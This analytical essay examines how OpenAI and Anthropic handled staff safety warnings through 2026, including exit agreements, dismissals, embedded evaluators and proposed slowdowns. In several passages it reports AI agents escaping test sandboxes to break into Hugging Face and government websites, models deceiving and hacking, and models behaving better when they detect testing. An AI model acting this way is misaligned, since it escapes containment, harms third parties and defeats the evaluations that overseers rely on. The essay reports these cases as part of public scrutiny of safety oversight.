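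Outside pressure pushed the tobacco and chemical companies toward caution, but at OpenAI, pressure from employees and an investor protected the chief executive. Many employees were angry that the board would not explain itself. They also stood to lose money, since a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not prevent his return.

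### Superalignment and the 20% promise

Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new team, which OpenAI called Superalignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

That wording allowed OpenAI to give the team much less than 20% of its total computing power. If the company had secured 100 units by July 2023, the team would get 20, or five a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, the team's share would fall from 5% to about 0.6% by the fourth year. An outsider who heard "20%" would probably have expected the team to get a fifth of all the company's computing power.

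People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024 said that the team never came close to 20% under any interpretation of the promise, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. That August, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and presented this as the original promise. But the 2023 promise was to one team working on superintelligence, while safety efforts across a company can include filtering ChatGPT's everyday answers. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it kept either version of the promise.

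Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, 2024. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and a month later he started a rival company devoted to safe superintelligence. Leike resigned at almost the same time and criticized the company on X. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities. He wanted the company to spend far more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next models.

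Altman replied that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. This was messaging, because he named no budget, team or date. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment that week and said it would spread the work across its research groups. OpenAI lost a critic who understood the problem when Leike went to Anthropic, a competitor, to continue the same research.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

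OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher on the Superalignment team, the month before. He was not a senior insider and had no authority over the company's security, but he did warn the board. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, he said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's defenses were far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with some directors after a security incident. He said that managers reprimanded him for sharing it, and that when they later fired him, they told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

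OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking. He acknowledges sending a document about preparing for advanced AI to three outside researchers, but says that he removed the sensitive parts first and that colleagues often asked outsiders for comments in this way. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and that it had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined.

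His removal was marginalization on either account. Retaliation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly his own description of a private conversation. The case also depends on whether staff routinely shared such documents, which outsiders can't check.

### The exit agreements

When people left OpenAI, the company asked them to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause that barred them from ever criticizing OpenAI, even using public information. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* explains that they also could not reveal that the agreement existed. As a result, if a former employee praised OpenAI or kept quiet, a journalist could not tell whether that was a free choice.

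The penalty for refusing to sign was the loss of vested equity. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units whose value rose with the company's, and employees earned, or vested, more of them the longer they stayed. Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, but OpenAI threatened to take back what they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Documents that Vox obtained gave people 60 days to sign. Even those who kept their units could sell them only in sales that OpenAI organized, and the company could exclude them. Brown & Williamson had put similar pressure on Jeffrey Wigand when it stopped his family's health insurance, but only after a dispute had begun. OpenAI's terms applied to everyone who left, whether or not they had complained, so they marginalized critics in advance rather than retaliating against them.

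Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more capable systems. He had spent two years on its governance and safety teams, mainly forecasting how AI would develop. He had relevant expertise but no authority over the models, so he was not quite a senior insider. When he left, he gave up his equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. On May 11 he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets put it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He gave it up to keep the option of criticizing OpenAI, though he said he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

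Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms on May 17, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman apologized on X. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he had not known the agreements allowed it. Vox then found that he had signed company documents containing the provision, though he may not have read them closely.

Later that month OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the clause bound both sides, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit agreement. These were real changes, made less than two weeks after Kokotajlo's comment. But AIWI traces the equity terms back to 2017, and OpenAI gave them up only when a reporter exposed them. More than 500 people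 may have signed, and five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Most people have no reason to announce their release, so the small number isn't suspicious in itself.

The change also required little of OpenAI. It let former employees speak, but it left the company's models, its schedule and anything else they might want to speak about as they were. Other companies could still write the same contract, and California later passed a law on whistleblowing at AI companies.

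### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and two came from Google DeepMind. They warned of dangers from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI that could lead to human extinction. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

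1. Do not enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
2. Create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. Support a culture of open criticism.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee who wrongly believes that the internal process has failed could publish something dangerous or help a competitor. The signers argued that a confidentiality agreement can cover almost everything a safety researcher knows, so without an exception, nobody outside the company would hear about a risk it chose to ignore.

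In Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI replied that it was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The reply was messaging, since the measures it cited, an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee, already existed when the letter came out. OpenAI had largely met the letter's first request in May, and the hotline met part of the second. In its statement, OpenAI agreed with the third in general terms and did not address the fourth.

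All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who still leads a research team there.

### Miles Brundage, Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig

People have left OpenAI for quite different reasons, though their departures are often lumped together as protests about catastrophe. Miles Brundage, a senior insider who advised the company's leaders on how ready they and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work), left in October 2024 after six years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that the world wasn't either. He thought OpenAI's leaders would agree. His warning was partly about catastrophic risk, but he didn't accuse OpenAI of silencing him. He said he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. OpenAI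 thanked him and broke up his team, AGI Readiness.

Steven Adler had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, so he spoke about the hazard as an expert. He left in late 2024 and announced his departure in January 2025, writing that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He argued that no laboratory knew how to align AGI, and that competition would push even a responsible company to cut corners. This warning was clearly about catastrophic risk and was directed at the whole industry. In October 2025 he made a separate complaint in the *New York Times*, that OpenAI was about to allow erotica on ChatGPT without proving that it had dealt with some users' mental health problems. That complaint is serious, but assessing it requires evidence about present users, and OpenAI could fix the problem without solving alignment.

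Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI as a researcher but was not a senior insider, resigned in February 2026 as the company began to test advertisements in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot their medical worries and private beliefs, and she feared that a business built on advertising would eventually use this information to manipulate them, much as Facebook had drifted away from its early promises on privacy. Her complaint has more in common with Béjar's than with Leike's. OpenAI went ahead with the tests, but said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not show conversations to advertisers. Those promises are more specific than most messaging, and someone could later catch the company breaking them.

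### The dissolved teams and the safety committee

OpenAI set up another team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 to help staff and the public understand its aim of making AGI benefit everyone. It disbanded the team in February 2026, moved its six or seven members elsewhere, and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". A spokesperson called this routine reorganization. The team had done more communication about safety than testing of models, so disbanding it probably mattered less than disbanding Superalignment. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research divisions under a new vice president, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left.

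OpenAI's case for spreading safety staff across the company is reasonable. A separate team can write papers that nobody building the product reads, as Timnit Gebru's team at Google sometimes found. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI researchers were still testing models for deception and writing formal arguments that a model was safe. But a researcher who reports to the person responsible for the next model is in a weaker position to argue for delaying it, a problem Boeing's authorized representatives also had. Whatever the motive, dissolving three teams in under two years marginalized the people who could most easily have argued with management as a group.

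The Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has gained independence and formal power over releases. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, Altman was a member. He left that September, and the committee became a board body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, with the power to delay a release until OpenAI addressed the committee's concerns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and obtained commitments that kept the committee under the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and preserved its power to halt releases.

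No case of the committee blocking a release appears to have become public, so its power is untested. The 2023 board also had formal power over Altman.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated models for the US government. He will attend board meetings of OpenAI's business arm but cannot vote there. On joining, he warned that AI could soon cause an irreversible loss of human control and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. If OpenAI had only wanted to look careful, it could have chosen someone less critical. The appointment changes who judges the evidence before a release, and it will have changed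 OpenAI's conduct if the committee delays or alters a model as a result.

### A pause and three dismissals

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI later said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox. Pausing was a real but temporary change, and OpenAI did it after an accident.

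Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in early September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Leike had said something similar when he left, but Pachocki was a serving executive and kept his job. He published his warning in the same week that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over its race with OpenAI.

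Some less senior staff fared worse. Around October 1, OpenAI fired three safety specialists, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, none of whom was close to top management. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine it independently. Wang had helped lead the program that wrote safety arguments, and had coined the term "pacing," which a July staff letter on slowing AI development made popular.

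CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company as saying that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was. Forlini (2026) reports the employees' side in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said a manager had told him, though not in writing, that he was being fired because of how he communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

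In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They wrote that until that week staff could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid. Their praise for the earlier culture makes the letter more credible and is also some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favor for the period before October.

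OpenAI may have had good reasons for the firings. A company can't let staff read executives' email or decide for themselves what to tell outsiders, and it may be unable to publish the details of a personnel case. But OpenAI also dismissed Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over what he had told people outside the company, and in both cases the employees said they had followed normal practice. If the rules on such contacts are vague, the company can tolerate a contact for months and then treat it as misconduct, and cautious staff will stop talking to outsiders. The firings count as marginalization, but retaliation remains unproven. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, points to a related problem, that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

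### The four embedded assessors

On September 12, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The three fired researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as a reason to end its work with METR, but on November 16 it announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, whose staff would work inside the company.

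METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will send six people for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone would notice it in the models' reasoning. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

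Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. It can redact non-public information from the report, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give the Safety and Security Committee a complete version of the report. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

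The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap, because a model can escape or sabotage research before any customer uses it. The committee will see those results, so much depends on whether it acts on them.

Access to employees is also limited. Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments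 exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

These agreements are a real change because they have dates and named participants, and they let outsiders examine training records and unreleased models. No law required them, although OpenAI says they fulfill a voluntary accord with the White House. They are still much less than Altman promised in September. Perhaps the most useful term is Apollo's and Transluce's right to describe what they could not see, since it stops OpenAI from presenting a narrow check as a full one.

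### The proposal for capability limits

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that human control was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit its lead over human abilities. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarizes the two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

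OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten on average (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. Companies can use this number to compare their models, and OpenAI has published its own scores. But perplexity doesn't show whether people can oversee a model, and OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Before OpenAI fired him, Korbak was investigating why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, so that limit may be close.

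Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until they do, the proposal is messaging, however sincerely they mean it. DuPont's 1975 pledge on CFCs also left the threshold open. OpenAI has a fair argument for common rules, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. But New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, says OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, which would be one way to bind its competitors too. OpenAI also says it bore "a real competitive cost" when it paused in September, which shows it can stop on its own when it considers the danger serious enough.

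## Anthropic and warnings that its leaders share

Seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long warned that AI could do enormous harm. Tobacco and chemical companies disputed what their scientists told them, but when a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of gambling with people's lives, the head of its alignment research publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone. Anthropic has continued to build more powerful models.

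### Mrinank Sharma and the February policy change

Mrinank Sharma's last day at Anthropic was February 9, 2026. He had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025, as Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He had also worked on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

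His resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, is hard to classify as a warning about a product. He wrote that the world was "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". He also said he might study poetry. He praised his colleagues and named no model or decision he objected to. He came closest to criticism when he wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

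In a footnote, Sharma said he had written about those pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one of them on strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He wanted to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him. He may have given Anthropic a precise warning that outsiders have never seen, or only general advice. Companies have ordinary reasons to keep planning documents private, but two years earlier the signers of the "Right to Warn" letter had complained that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from sharing their concerns with the public.

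That same month, February 2026, Anthropic weakened its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The first version, published in September 2023, had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. No known evidence connects the change to Sharma's departure.

By June the company was asking for a coordinated pause instead. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes Anthropic's proposal for a way to slow or stop development if AI began improving itself faster than society could cope. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying it expected to slow down or pause if its closest competitors did the same and others could verify it.

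Anthropic had a serious reason to drop the old commitment, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead. But if every company waits for the others to stop, none of them will. DuPont's 1975 pledge on CFCs depended only on the evidence of harm, whereas Anthropic could now accept that the evidence was alarming and still have no obligation to pause.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

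On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures at first. On September 9, Nolan (2026) put the count at more than 1,300 in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, although other outlets still gave the lower figure that day.

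The letter's signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the staff warnings in tobacco, chemicals and aviation had gone up the hierarchy to someone who could say no. Here, some company leaders signed too, and the signers addressed the government. They did not ask any company to slow down by itself, so a co-founder could sign the letter and still approve the next training run without contradicting it.

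### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on Tuesday, September 8, California time, according to the post's timestamp, though Nolan dates it to Monday. Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He had worked in the field for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. He understood how companies make models more capable, but he was not a senior insider, because he had no authority over safety and no known access to top management.

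"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. In his view, OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible as they were. The charge against Anthropic is in some ways harder to answer, because better evidence might lead a company that underestimates a danger to change course, but Anthropic's staff already believed the evidence.

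Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was too weak to withstand the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he thought helped people justify continuing.

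Coxon had little financial reason to promote AI companies by warning of extinction. Critics of the companies often call such warnings advertising, because they imply that the product is very powerful. Anthropic employees' equity starts to vest after six months, and Coxon left after four. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had just accused OpenAI of recklessness.

He also claimed that executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press and admitted their fear in private. Outsiders usually can't check such a claim, but two of his former colleagues confirmed much of it that night.

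### Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within 90 minutes of Coxon's post. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that people at the company "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the risk over the next decade was above 10%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he also said he thought the company was doing what it could, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

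Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, posted late that evening and said he was not speaking for his employer. Marks wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He blamed commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise win. He said researchers could nudge AI systems toward better behavior but could not reliably align them. He said the plan, insofar as one existed, was to make AI systems good enough at alignment research that they could align their successors better than people can align today's models.

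Both men were senior insiders who led teams working on the hazard, so their statements are more informative than Coxon's. Hubinger's 10% is still a personal judgment. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. But that survey set no deadline, and Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, so he was a good deal more pessimistic than the comparison suggests.

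Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment from the Associated Press or The Philadelphia Inquirer. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) could cite only an earlier statement that the company was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Amodei came closest to giving an official answer on Saturday, September 12, when he published an essay calling for a slowdown. He attributed his change of mind to faster AI progress and to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, but Coxon's post and the replies to it had dominated discussion of AI all week.

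Neither Hubinger nor Marks is known to have suffered for speaking. The New Voice of Ukraine was still calling Hubinger the head of alignment science on November 26. This compares well with how Philip Morris treated Victor DeNoble. But it is a limited test of Anthropic's tolerance, because Hubinger had defended the company's intentions and Amodei agreed with much of what both men said. A better test would be how Anthropic treated a team leader who publicly told it to stop training unilaterally.

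Newport, a critic of the company, was more shocked by the two replies than by the resignation. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* treats the replies as close to a threat, because the people describing the danger were also creating it. That is unfair to two researchers whose job is to reduce the danger, but it is harder to dismiss as a description of the company's position, since few other businesses could admit to such a risk and continue operating as usual the next day.

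When a company agrees with a warning and keeps going, its critics lose their most effective tactic, which is to prove that it hid what it knew. Tobacco executives denied that nicotine was addictive, so a leaked memo could ruin them. 3M called the discovery of PFOS in blood banks a complete surprise, and its own files later contradicted it. Critics can't expose Anthropic this way because its leaders acknowledge the danger openly. That openness is valuable because regulators and the public can act on the information decades earlier than they could with cigarettes. But it shifts the argument from whether the danger is real to whether the company is justified in continuing, which laboratory tests can't settle.

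### The argument for staying at the frontier

Amodei has explained the company's reasoning at length, most fully in an essay from November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It comes down to five premises:

1. Many companies and governments can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. The danger is not fixed. It depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models.
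3. Anthropic will take more care than whoever would lead in its place.
4. A leading company can pull its competitors toward safer practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".
5. These benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by speeding up the whole field.

The first premise is strongest for China, where an American company's restraint would probably change little. It is weaker for Anthropic's American rivals. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, so by their own account they would welcome a slowdown too. Saying so is easy, though, and OpenAI had started training a model much more powerful than Astra, its best public one, on August 28. Stanciuc calls this a trap in which everyone believes the risk is real and nobody believes they can stop alone. Companies that cite one another as a reason to continue are partly creating the race that each of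 them treats as inevitable.

The second premise fits the record in other industries. MCAS was dangerous because Boeing let it rely on one sensor, and Boeing later fixed that. But the comparison assumes that engineers know how to make the technology safe. If Hubinger is right that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, even a careful company might fail. Amodei believes that building AI safely is possible and says that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Anthropic itself would decide when that condition had been met, as DuPont did with its pledge.

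To accept the third premise, outsiders must trust the company's opinion of itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. He objects that Anthropic is winning the race those incentives created and should not be the one to set the race's speed. Amodei can answer that he is asking for outside evaluators and binding laws rather than permission to police himself, but Anthropic is policing itself until those laws exist.

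Amodei's evidence for the race to the top comes mainly from recruiting. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In a more public example, OpenAI promised outside evaluators deep access soon after Anthropic did, and had signed up four organizations by mid-November. Anthropic's influence can presumably also weaken safety commitments, since a competitor that wants to abandon a promise to pause can now point out that Anthropic abandoned its own.

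Amodei concedes the difficulty with the fifth premise. He writes that the race to the top works best for the leader, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose, as a made-up example, that the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if Anthropic left the field. If its influence on other companies cuts the risk by a quarter, the chance falls to 15%. If the extra competition then raises the risk by a third, because everyone has less time for safety work, the chance returns to 20%, the same as if Anthropic had left. Nobody has measured either effect, and the people at Anthropic who estimate them have careers and fortunes that depend on the answer.

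On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". Its central charge was that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the abandoned commitments to pause. They counted over 1,000 signatures by November 24, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. People with such different aims may not agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and the statement does not prove that the world would be safer without the company. It does identify the gap between the third premise and the fifth, since a company can be more careful than OpenAI and still make the race more dangerous.

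### METR's access and other changes at Anthropic

Several things changed at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the most concrete being a restriction on its own tests. That summer Anthropic had disclosed that its models, like OpenAI's, had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems, and it had paused some evaluations. On October 9 it reported further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension changed a decision that staff make every day, but it was narrow and followed embarrassing accidents. Nobody has shown that a staff warning caused it.

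The most important change was Amodei's commitment, in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic without waiting for other companies or a law. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the nonprofit that also works with OpenAI, had received this access. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is slightly generous, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask its examiners to leave.

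Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require what it calls narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. An early METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on November 5 and was based on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

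The company said that publishing the evidence could help other developers speed up, which is a good reason to leave it out of a report on the dangers of faster AI. But a company would also want to hide such evidence from competitors for commercial reasons, and a reader can't tell which motive mattered more. METR could at least publish its conclusion and disclose how much was missing. Jeffrey Wigand's colleagues at British American Tobacco had no such right when the minutes of their Vancouver meeting were shortened.

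METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that having outsiders inside the company made it more candid, although it may already have been preparing the disclosure. The admission would have meant more a year earlier, because since February Anthropic has had no unilateral promise to pause and can report meeting the threshold without having to do so.

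### Amodei's calls for a slowdown and for legislation

Amodei had been asking for regulation well before Coxon resigned, for instance in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June. His request in September to go slower was new. He wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considered current models worth studying because they could deceive and hack, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

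He gave an unusually specific forecast of what might happen otherwise. After OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike most corporate statements about risk, this forecast can be checked, because anyone will be able to see by September 2027 whether such an attack has become possible.

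Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic could carry out only the first, embedded evaluators, on its own. The second was common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that leaders of other large AI companies supported him. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination were legally challenging, since competitors who agree to hold back a product can violate antitrust law. In practice, companies therefore need government help, and each has a respectable reason to do nothing until it comes.

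In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside them. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without restraint, perhaps by requiring a 60- to 90-day wait before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The government could also block training it judged too risky. He still opposed a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable".

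This is much more specific than OpenAI's proposal for capability limits, because a law could require a 60-day wait, and regulators could check whether a company had complied. Anthropic could also adopt the wait immediately on its own. Amodei says the company has taken first steps toward following the framework voluntarily and hopes to formalize them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the established companies that ask for them. But a self-interested proposal can still be good. DuPont wanted the restrictions on CFCs to cover its rivals, and those restrictions still protected the ozone layer.

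The larger obstacle is that the federal government has mostly opposed a slowdown. Trump called the demands for one a "hoax" that would help China, though his administration did agree to a voluntary accord with AI companies in September. By contrast, states, regulators or Congress eventually forced the tobacco companies, Boeing and Meta to act. Amodei's calls therefore can't count as real change at Anthropic yet. They would if Congress passed the law, or if the company delayed a model because of them.

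### The share offering and the unreleased models

The day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The base offering raised about $81 billion, the most on record, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Ten weeks earlier, the head of Anthropic's alignment research had said that AI might well kill everyone within ten years.

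The money pays for safety research as well as larger models. But a company with public shareholders disappoints more people when it delays a product, and its employees can see every day what a delay would cost them. The New Voice of Ukraine reported that, after the offering, Amodei promised Anthropic would not speed up training and deployment until it was confident enough in its models' safety, and would not yield to business or political pressure. He says the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead before. The promise has not yet been tested with this much money at stake, and "confident enough" has no numerical threshold.

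Five days after the offering, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Axios. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Because the sources were anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how many employees share each view or how senior they are.

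One difficulty they described was that models increasingly recognize when people are testing them, and may behave better during tests. Coxon had told Axios in September that this was "just a daily fact" of working with the models. It makes testing, the usual way of settling a dispute about safety, less reliable. Morton Thiokol's engineers lacked data on cold O-rings, but an O-ring behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

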